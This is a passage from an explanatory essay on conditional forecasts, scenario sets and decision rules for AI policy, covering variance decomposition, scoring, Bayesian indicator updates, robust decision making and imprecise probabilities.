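- **They disagree about pace.** Both expect 6% growth with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and B gives it 10%.
- **They disagree about effects.** Both give rapid progress a 25% chance and expect 2% growth without it. With it, A expects 8.4% and B expects 3.6%.

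The overall forecasts are the same in both cases, so only the conditional forecasts show why the experts disagree. Karger and colleagues measured the two kinds of disagreement by pooling the economists' forecasts and splitting the *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean, into four parts. The table applies their method to our two experts, assuming that each forecast within a scenario has a standard deviation of 1 point.

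| Source of variance | A and B disagree about pace | A and B disagree about effects | Economists, growth to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 1.00 | 1.00 | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 0 | **1.44** | **16.1%** |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 2.64 | 3.00 | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | **0.36** | 0 | **0.3%** |
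| Total | 4.00 | 5.44 | 100% |

The 1.44 comes from the rapid scenario, where each expert's forecast is 2.4 points from their shared average of 6%. It is the square of 2.4 (5.76) times the scenario's 25% chance. The 0.36 is the squared difference in growth between the scenarios (4² = 16) times the variance of the two probabilities (0.15² = 0.0225).

Among the economists, disagreement about AI's economic effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite. Their method doesn't force this result, since disagreement about pace is larger in an example they invented.

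Economists disagree about the pace of AI, despite the 0.3% figure. The middle half gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. This disagreement adds little variance because the economists expect rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If they expected it to add five points, the same disagreement would contribute about 25 times as much variance. Cunningham could still be right about a debate that includes more people who expect explosive growth.

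The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave percentiles only for the rapid one. Two economists who disagree about whether progress will be slow or moderate can therefore appear to disagree about effects. If half of the economists split the remaining probability 80:20 between slow and moderate, and the other half split it 20:80, then with growth of 2.0% and 2.6% in the two scenarios, this would add a variance of about 0.03. The study attributes a variance of about 0.36 to effects and 0.007 to pace. Moving 0.03 from effects to pace would cut the ratio to about 9 to 1, so disagreement about effects would still be much larger than disagreement about pace.

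Respondents may also have imagined different versions of the same scenario. Their written explanations suggest that those who departed from the description mostly assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues think these differences account for little of the disagreement.

Most of the variance in the pooled growth forecast comes from each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario. Learning that progress will not be rapid would reduce the forecast's standard deviation only from 1.49 to 1.36 points, so these scenarios are not much help to someone who mainly wants to predict growth in the late 2020s.

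### Conditional forecasts of policies and risks

In 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030:

- **The Pause Perdures.** Society chooses to stop at systems not much more capable than GPT-4, and laws enforce the limit.
- **Gatekeeper.** An international organization controls the only superintelligent AI and prevents rivals.
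- **Accelerando, Diminuendo.** Competing companies build AI that brings great benefits, then people hand over more and more decisions to it, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply.
- **Crash on Takeoff.** A company secretly uses AI to improve itself, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

Participants identified developments that could lead to each scenario and made forecasts conditional on events and policies, but they did not publish probabilities for the scenarios themselves. For example, they gave US limits on computing power for AI training a 10% chance by 2025, or 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first. About 20 people took part, but only five or six answered a typical question, so one person could easily move the median. Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative.

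The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a much larger exercise, the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, which ran in May and June 2026. These are some of the median expert's forecasts:

| Forecast | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
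| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts expect losses to more than double by 2031, from nearly $21 billion in 2025, even if AI progress is slow. Their forecast for 2031 is about 52% higher if progress is rapid. The scenarios make a large difference to this forecast, unlike to the economists' forecasts of growth.

### Scoring the scenario that occurs

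An economist might forecast growth in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, but at most one of the three forecasts can be scored. If a panel decides that progress was moderate, the other two remain unscored. If the panel chooses the wrong scenario, the scorer will grade the wrong forecast.

A proper score still works for conditional forecasts if the scorer applies it only to the forecast for the scenario that occurs. A forecaster can't improve the score of one conditional forecast by distorting another, so the best strategy is still to report each one honestly. With the logarithmic score, the penalties for the scenario's probability and the conditional forecast add up to the penalty for their joint probability. Suppose a forecaster gave rapid progress a 14% chance and, within it, gave growth above 4% a 30% chance. If both happen, the penalties are 1.97 and 1.20, which sum to 3.17,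 the penalty for a joint probability of 0.14 × 0.30, or 4.2%.

But forecasters have little incentive to work hard on an unlikely scenario. If careless work adds 1 point to the penalty in the rapid scenario, a forecaster who gives that scenario 14% expects to lose only 0.14 points. The scorer could multiply penalties in that scenario by seven, but must fix the multiplier in advance. Dividing the penalty by the forecaster's own probability would reward them for overstating that probability. Karger and colleagues avoided these difficulties by paying respondents for their time and offering prizes for good explanations, so respondents had no financial incentive to be accurate.

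Forecasts conditional on unlikely scenarios are also rarely scored, so they provide little evidence about who makes them well. Someone who made conditional forecasts for 20 unrelated technologies, each with a 14% chance of rapid progress, could expect to have fewer than three scored. For AI in 2030, the scenario has only one chance to occur. Workshop participants at AI Pathways gave a 7% chance to a policy that would stop AI agents from calling the language models they run on, so their forecast of what would happen under that policy will probably never be tested.

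Forecasters can lose the incentive to be honest if their forecasts determine which scenario occurs. Suppose officials will adopt whichever of two policies has the better forecast. A forecaster who knows little about one of them can predict that it would be a disaster. The officials then reject it, and nobody can score the prediction. Scoring works best when the forecaster has no influence over which scenario occurs, which is roughly true of an economist forecasting growth under rapid AI progress.

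### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

A forecast of growth "if progress is rapid" includes everything the forecaster would expect in such a world, even things that AI didn't cause. Suppose the world is equally likely to be stable or in conflict. Rapid AI progress has a 24% chance in a stable world and a 4% chance in a world in conflict, or 14% overall. Without rapid progress, growth would be 3% in a stable world and 2% in a world in conflict. Rapid progress adds exactly 1 percentage point in either.

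If AI progress turns out to be rapid, the world has an 86% chance of being stable, and expected growth is 3.86%. If progress isn't rapid, the chance of stability is 44% and expected growth is 2.44%. The two growth forecasts differ by 1.42 percentage points, but rapid AI progress itself adds only 1 point. The other 0.42 points arise because stability both makes rapid progress more likely and raises growth.

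The cybercrime forecasts show the same problem. The experts expect higher losses in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is rapid. AI in 2030 can't cause crimes in 2026, but the forecasts make sense because a world with very advanced AI in 2030 probably already had faster progress in 2026.

Karger and colleagues calculate that there would be about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 under rapid progress than under slow progress. They multiply the 4.2-point difference in participation between the two scenarios by an adult population of 270 million to get about 11 million, then round down. They caution that the two scenarios would differ in other ways, so the figure is not a clean estimate of AI's effect.

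The distinction between a conditional forecast and a causal effect matters most for policy. Participants at AI Pathways gave a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own software if governments did not restrict the agents' access to language models, and a 67% chance if they did. Metaculus treated this difference as a reason to promote the restrictions. But governments might impose them only after a frightening incident, when self-improvement was already close. The restrictions could then be more effective than the 23-point gap suggests. If governments instead imposed them when companies were already cautious, the gap would exaggerate their effect.

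A survey can ask the causal question directly. Karger and colleagues told respondents to estimate the effect of each of six policies in isolation, ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. The median economist thought a retraining program would raise labor force participation in 2030 by 1 percentage point under rapid progress, which Karger and colleagues equate to 2.76 million people. The causal question is the right one for a policymaker, but forecasts that answer it are harder to score because nobody will see the same economy both with and without the program.

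### Indicators that arrive before 2030

The panel's verdict in 2030 will come too late to help anyone prepare. Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose linking long-range scenarios to clusters of short-term questions whose answers would make some scenarios more likely and others less. They argue that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, but can forecast nearer events well. Each question must be clear enough that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means.

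Their example uses four scenarios for China in 2050, from triumph to implosion. To look for early signs of triumph, forecasters could be asked whether China's economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023 and when its international television network will overtake Voice of America's weekly audience in Africa. No single answer would be strong evidence for one scenario, but several forecasts moving in the same direction might justify a change of strategy. Because people forecast the answers, officials can act on a rising probability before the event happens.

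Governments have long watched for warning signs, such as large troop movements, but Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see evidence for it everywhere. Precise questions leave less room for this, and a varied cluster of questions reduces the risk of relying on one unimportant sign. Scoblic and Tetlock also recommend questions that could count against a scenario, though their own question about 10% growth does this poorly. A "yes" would be strong evidence of triumph, but a "no" would be only weak evidence against it, because growth that fast was unlikely in any scenario.

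*Future Indices*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a simplified version of the method, which CSET tried on its forecasting platform, Foretell. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, from RAND and Metaculus (Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, 2026), describes a more detailed version. Analysts break each scenario into the forces behind it, then into observable signals, and turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions. They use the results to update the scenarios and reconsider their assumptions when an answer is surprising.

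### Updating 39, 47 and 14

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an indicator should change the scenario probabilities. Suppose the indicator is whether, by the end of 2027, AI will reliably complete software projects that take an experienced person a month. The chances of a "yes" in each scenario are invented.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 39% | 47% | 14% | 100% |
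| Chance of "yes" in this scenario | 10% | 40% | 80% | |
| Starting probability × chance of "yes" | 3.9% | 18.8% | 11.2% | 33.9% |
| New probability after "yes" | 11.5% | 55.5% | **33.0%** | 100% |
| New probability after "no" | 53.1% | 42.7% | **4.2%** | 100% |

The third row gives the probability that each scenario and a "yes" both occur. Dividing each entry by the row's total, 33.9%, gives each scenario's new probability after a "yes". The "no" row is calculated the same way from the chances of a "no".

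If we treat the economists' medians as averages, their conditional forecasts give an overall growth forecast for the late 2040s that rises from 2.6% to 2.9% after a "yes" and falls to 2.4% after a "no". The probability of rapid progress more than doubles after a "yes", but the growth forecast changes much less because the economists expect similar growth in all three scenarios. A forecaster who expected 10% growth under rapid progress would have to revise that forecast much more.

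The probabilities can also change before the question resolves. Suppose new evidence raises the chance of a "yes" from 34% to 60%, and affects the scenario probabilities only through that question. The probability of rapid progress is then 0.6 × 33.0% + 0.4 × 4.2%, or about 21%.

Forecasters can easily double-count evidence from two similar indicators. If a second software question has the same chances of a "yes" as the first and is independent of it within each scenario, a second "yes" raises the probability of rapid progress from 33% to 53%. But if the second result always matches the first, it adds no information, and the probability should stay at 33%. Real indicators will usually fall between these cases, so a cluster should include measures of robotics, research and business use as well as several software benchmarks.

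The analyst should write down the chances of each answer in each scenario before seeing the answer. Otherwise, someone who favors the rapid scenario can decide afterwards that almost any answer supports it. If the answer had only a 2% chance in all three scenarios, Bayes' rule would leave their probabilities at 39%, 47% and 14%, but the surprise would be a good reason to rewrite the scenarios and the forecasts attached to them.

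## Making decisions with scenario sets, with and without probabilities

An official who has to choose an AI policy this year must do so before knowing which scenario will come true. Forecasters would give the official a probability for each scenario, but many scenario planners refuse to. Climate researchers have argued since 2001 about whether to assign probabilities to scenarios.

### The dispute over probabilities

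In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* and declined to say how likely any of them was. One reason for caution, according to the report, is that some of the uncertainty comes from factors the analysts don't know about and so have left out, and nobody can quantify that part.

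The climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that the first step in combating global warming is to assess how likely it is. Two months later Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, disagreed, arguing that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had been the lead author of the IPCC's scenarios.

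The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) summarizes both sides of the debate over whether experts should assign probabilities to scenarios. If experts don't supply probabilities, decision-makers will make up their own, without the techniques that experts use to control known biases. But if the models and their inputs are themselves in dispute, the experts' probabilities may misrepresent how much anyone knows. Some climate modelers supplied their own weights in July 2001, when they treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely so that they could calculate probabilities for future warming. Equal weights still favor whichever kind of future has the most versions on the list.

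In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) argue against relying on consensus probabilities when uncertainty is *deep*, meaning that decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. They argue that wrong probabilities can lead a government to prepare too narrowly, and that officials will tend to believe whichever probabilities suit their values. Leaving out probabilities doesn't remove the second danger, since an official given five unweighted scenarios can also pick the one that suits them.

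The UK Government sided with the planners in 2026 and treated the likelihood of its five AI scenarios as out of scope. It describes deep uncertainty as something that more data can't resolve. That seems too strong for AI, because test results from 2027 could make some of the scenarios much less plausible. The government also judges likelihood elsewhere in the same document. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated and adoption to keep increasing.

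Planners also worry that readers will treat the scenario with the highest probability as the forecast and ignore the others. That worry is reasonable if the scenario has only a 47% chance, because it will probably not happen. But readers can also treat one scenario as the forecast when no probabilities are given, since a detailed story tends to seem more likely than it is.

### Three rules, three answers

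How much the probabilities matter depends on the decision. Suppose a government is preparing for job losses from AI. It can wait, start a small retraining program that it can expand later, or build a full program now. The costs below are invented, are in billions of dollars, and include both the program and the harm it fails to prevent.

| Option | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Expected cost | Largest regret |
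|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 60 | **13.1** | 32 |
| Small program | 8 | 12 | 40 | 14.4 | **12** |
| Full program | 25 | 25 | 28 | 25.4 | 25 |

The *expected cost* weights each scenario by the economists' average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. By this rule the government should wait.

*Minimax regret* needs no probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is its cost minus the cost of the best option in that scenario. If progress is rapid, the full program has the lowest cost, 28, so waiting has a regret of 32 and the small program has a regret of 12. The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret across scenarios, which here is the small program.

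A third rule is to choose an option that performs satisfactorily in every scenario. If the government can't tolerate a cost above 30, only the full program qualifies. With a limit of 45, the small program would also qualify, and the rule would give no basis for choosing between them.

If we add a fourth scenario, an AI takeoff in which the three options cost 150, 120 and 60, the largest regrets become 90, 60 and 25. Minimax regret then switches from the small program to the full one, no matter how unlikely the takeoff is. If we move one percentage point of probability from rapid progress to the takeoff, the expected costs are 14.0, 15.2 and 25.7, so waiting is still the cheapest. No option satisfies the third rule any longer, because each now costs more than 30 in at least one scenario.

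Adding an option can have the same effect as adding a scenario. With the original three scenarios, adding an emergency program that costs 50, 50 and 10 raises the regret of the other options under rapid progress. The largest regrets become 50 for waiting, 30 for the small program, 25 for the full program and 50 for the emergency program. Minimax regret again selects the full program, although the only change is an option that the rule rejects. A government that uses minimax regret therefore still has to judge likelihood, because someone must decide which scenarios and options are realistic enough to list, and that decision can determine the answer.

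We can also use the expected-cost calculation to find how likely rapid progress must be to justify each option. If the probabilities of slow and moderate progress stay in a 39:47 ratio, waiting has the lowest expected cost when the chance of rapid progress is below 19%, the small program does between 19% and 55%, and the full program does above 55%. Two officials who put that chance at 5% and 14% can therefore agree to wait without settling their disagreement.

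Lempert and colleagues distinguish probabilities that describe the world from probabilities that only help to compare policies, such as the probability at which one policy becomes better than another. They recommend using probabilities in roughly the second way. In their example, a government has a plan for cutting emissions, and a chart shows how likely severe climate damage and high climate variability would each have to be before it should switch to a different plan. The other uncertainties in the study had little effect on the choice, so nobody needed to agree on them.

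### Robust decision making

*Robust decision making* starts from the available policies and looks for futures in which they fail. It works like this:

1. List the policies and decide what would count as failure.
2. Choose one or more computer models and a plausible range for each uncertain input.
3. Generate thousands of futures by varying the inputs, and run each policy in each future.
4. Separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds, and look for a simple description of the failures. That description is a scenario.
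5. Look for a cheap change to the policy that would prevent many of the failures, then test the changed policy.
6. Report the failures that remain, and how likely they would have to be to justify choosing another policy.

Suppose analysts test the small retraining program. It can train 200,000 people a year at first and 800,000 after an expansion, which begins at the first warning sign and takes two years. The analysts generate 10,000 futures, spread evenly over job losses of zero to 1 million a year and warning times of zero to four years. The program fails if annual job losses exceed its annual training capacity when the losses begin.

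It fails in about 5,000 futures. In 4,000 of them, more than 200,000 jobs are lost a year with less than two years' warning. In the other 1,000, the warning is longer but losses exceed 800,000. The main scenario to worry about is therefore large job losses with little warning. Sorting the futures into slow, moderate and rapid would not have revealed this. If the government signs contracts with colleges in advance, so that the expansion takes only six months, failures fall to about 2,750.

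The five UK scenarios are also meant for testing policies. But a policy could do well in all five and still fail if AI became very capable while few people used it, a combination that none of them covers.

The figure of 5,000 failures out of 10,000 depends on the ranges, so it doesn't mean that the program has a 50% chance of failing. Raising the upper limit on job losses to 2 million would increase the failures to 7,500 without any new evidence about AI. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that analysts use judgment in choosing the models, ranges and policies, and they advise reviewers to ask which plausible futures the analysts neglected.

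Lempert and colleagues also argue that the method gives analysts a better incentive, because people looking for failures have a reason to consider more futures, whereas people whose job is to predict may feel they have done well when they narrow the uncertainty. They think that predicting first and then choosing is probably more useful when the problem is scientifically well defined or a government has few ways to hedge. It also requires less computing.

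### When a list of scenarios is enough

Some decisions need neither thousands of futures nor exact probabilities. If a government can prepare for each scenario separately, preparing pays when:

probability of the scenario > cost of preparing / loss that preparing would avoid

The ratio on the right is λ, the cut-off for a threshold set. The government should prepare for the scenarios in the set, and the exact probabilities don't affect that decision.

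The ratio can differ between scenarios, as in this invented example, with costs and losses in billions of dollars:

| Scenario | Cost of preparing | Loss avoided | λ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 4 | 25% | 39% |
| Moderate | 3 | 10 | 30% | 47% |
| Rapid | 6 | 50 | 12% | 14% |

All three preparations are worthwhile. But a forecaster who published one list for all readers at λ = 20% would leave out rapid progress, and this government would wrongly fail to prepare for it. Another reader, whose preparations cost half as much as the losses they avoid, would be wrong to prepare for slow or moderate progress even though both are on the list. A threshold set is sufficient only for readers whose cost-to-loss ratio matches its cut-off. If readers' ratios differ, the forecaster should publish several lists or the probabilities.

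A list is also not enough when the budget is limited. Preparing for all three scenarios costs $10 billion. If the government has only $6 billion, it can prepare for rapid progress alone or for slow and moderate progress together. With the probabilities in the table, the first choice avoids an expected loss of 0.14 × 50 = $7 billion and costs $6 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion. The second avoids 0.39 × 4 + 0.47 × 10 = $6.26 billion and costs $4 billion, for a net gain of $2.26 billion. Now suppose another forecaster lists the same three scenarios but gives slow, moderate and rapid progress probabilities of 35%, 40% and 25%. The net gain becomes $6.5 billion for the first choice and $1.4 billion for the second, so the government should prepare for rapid progress instead.

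The simple rule can also reject a worthwhile preparation when that preparation helps in several scenarios. A team that can evaluate dangerous AI systems might cost $2 billion and prevent a $10 billion loss in any of three scenarios, each with a 15% chance. All three fall below the 20% cut-off, so the rule would leave them off the list. Together they have a 45% chance, so the team would prevent an expected loss of $4.5 billion, more than twice its cost.

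### RAND's advice on AGI

The research organization RAND applies similar ideas to AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to plan around a single date. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to deal with, especially those for which governments are unprepared. They compare this to defense planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

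This advice still relies on likelihood, since "plausible" is a rough judgment of it. Sarma and colleagues also use forecasts as evidence. They rate specific predictions of when AGI will arrive as weak signals, but rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a strong one and tell officials to take it seriously.

They sort policies by how much each depends on the date. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination are useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives early, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Timing should also differ by subject:

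- **Security** measures should respond to what AI systems have demonstrably become able to do, even before companies release them.
- **Research and infrastructure** spending should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting is costly.
- **Help for workers** can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments must build the capacity to provide it in advance, because that takes years of legislation and administration.

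The last point supports a program like the small one in our example. At a 14% chance of rapid progress, that program has a slightly higher expected cost than waiting, so the case for it depends on how much a government would pay to keep the option of expanding quickly.

For security, Sarma and colleagues recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be much worse than building evaluation capacity too early. In the cost–loss rule, this means λ is small. They also give the main objection, that this reasoning can justify almost any precaution. If a measure costs a thousandth of the catastrophe it would prevent, a 0.1% chance of that catastrophe justifies it, and few people can confidently rule out a chance that small. The rule still works if the cost includes everything the measure prevents people from doing. But as Sarma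 and colleagues point out, nobody can count the innovations that a premature regulation discouraged, so officials are likely to underestimate the cost and set λ too low.

They suggest concrete triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against tying automatic responses to these triggers, because experts dispute what a milestone means even after AI has passed it. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

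A trigger is more useful if the government works out beforehand which option it would favor. In the earlier indicator example, news that AI can reliably complete month-long software projects raised the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 33% and lowered the chance of slow progress to 11.5%. With those probabilities, the expected costs are 25.4 for waiting, 20.8 for the small program and 26.0 for the full one. The government would therefore know in advance that such news favors starting the small program, though it could still reconsider if other circumstances had changed.

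### Ranges of probability

A forecaster who finds 14% too exact but still wants to use numbers can give a range, such as 10–25% for "rapid". For our government, this range rules out the full program, which needs a probability above 55%, but it isn't enough to choose between the other two options.

| Expected cost | Rapid at 10% | Rapid at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | **10.9** | 19.1 |
| Small program | 13.2 | **17.6** |
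| Full program | 25.3 | 25.8 |

A cautious official who compares the options by their highest expected cost across the range would choose the small program, while one who uses the midpoint, 17.5%, would narrowly choose to wait. If the range were 5–15%, both would choose to wait.

It is less clear how to check whether a range was right. Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, begin by asking what it means to say that the chance of rain is between 20% and 30%. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes that, over a long series of forecasts, the number of events that happen should lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. If someone gives 10–25% on each of 20 questions, between two and five of the events should happen. This test has the same weakness as coverage, because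 a forecaster who always says "0–100%" always passes.

A score that penalized vagueness correctly would solve this, but Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous single-number score is strictly proper for lower and upper probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet prove a similar result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). They treat the forecaster's belief as a set of probabilities and require the honest report to do at least as well as any other report under every probability in the set.

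The squared-error penalty shows why this is impossible. Someone who believes and reports an exact probability p expects a penalty of p(1 − p), which is 0.090 at 10%, 0.144 at 17.5% and 0.188 at 25%. The report "10–25%" has one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so its expected penalty is a straight line in p. For the range to do at least as well as the exact reports at both ends, that line can be no higher than 0.090 at 10% and 0.188 at 25%, which makes it at most 0.139 at 17.5%. Someone who believes exactly 17.5% would therefore expect a lower penalty from reporting the range than from reporting 17.5%. If the scorer raises the penalty for the range to prevent this, someone whose belief really is vague has a reason to report an exact probability they don't hold. Every strictly proper score for exact probabilities has this problem, because the expected penalty for honest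 reports always curves above the straight line between any two of its points.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that nobody can consistently hold two views that the philosopher Jim Joyce held: that beliefs are rational because of their closeness to the truth, and that a rational belief can be a set of probabilities. But the theorem doesn't show that ranges are useless to a decision-maker, and researchers have found ways to elicit them by changing the task.

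Singh and colleagues consider a user who turns a range into one number by taking a weighted average of its ends, and a forecaster who evaluates their own uncertainty with the same weights. If the forecaster knows that the weights are equal, "10–25%" and "17.5%" lead to the same number, so the forecaster has no reason to report the range. If the user instead draws the weights at random after seeing the report, a wrong endpoint will distort the number for almost every draw, so the forecaster does best by reporting both ends honestly. In their scheme, the forecaster earns a share of the user's results. This would work poorly for our government, because every probability below 19% leads to the same decision to wait, and so to the same payment.

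*Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2025) instead asks which exact forecasts a person would consider acceptable under an ordinary proper score. If the person accepts every forecast that is best under at least one probability they entertain, their answers reveal the whole set, including any gaps. But someone who wants the best worst-case expected score will name only one forecast. Under the Brier score, it is the probability in their range closest to 50%, so someone whose range is 10–25% would say 25%. To interpret the answers, the analyst has to know how the person decides which forecasts are acceptable.

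The simplest case is a person who has an exact probability in mind but must choose from a fixed list of ranges, as weather services do when they announce a 10–20% chance of rain. Mitchell and Ferro, in *Proper Scoring Rules for Interval Probabilistic Forecasts*, derive a proper score for this task:

Penalty = (o − lower end) × (o − upper end)

Here o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The list has to be fixed in advance because forecasters who could choose any range would say "0–100%", which always has a penalty of zero, the lowest possible.

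Scoring the midpoint of the range with the Brier score is proper only if all the ranges are equally wide. Mitchell and Ferro used real rain forecasts to simulate forecasters who try to get the best score from midpoints of unequal ranges. For forecasts 12 hours ahead, these forecasters would have chosen a range that didn't contain their own probability about 5% of the time at Heathrow Airport and 11.5% at Perth Airport. Their measured skill hardly changed, so a scorer who looked only at the results might not have noticed that they were misreporting.

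Unequal ranges let a survey match its answers to the options in a decision. The government in our example could ask experts whether the chance of rapid progress is 0–19%, 19–55% or 55–100%, since each range favors a different option. With midpoint scoring, an expert who believes the chance is 21% would do best by choosing 0–19%, the range that favors waiting. With Mitchell and Ferro's score, the expert's expected penalty is 0.170 for 0–19% and 0.159 for 19–55%, so the expert does best by honestly choosing 19–55%.
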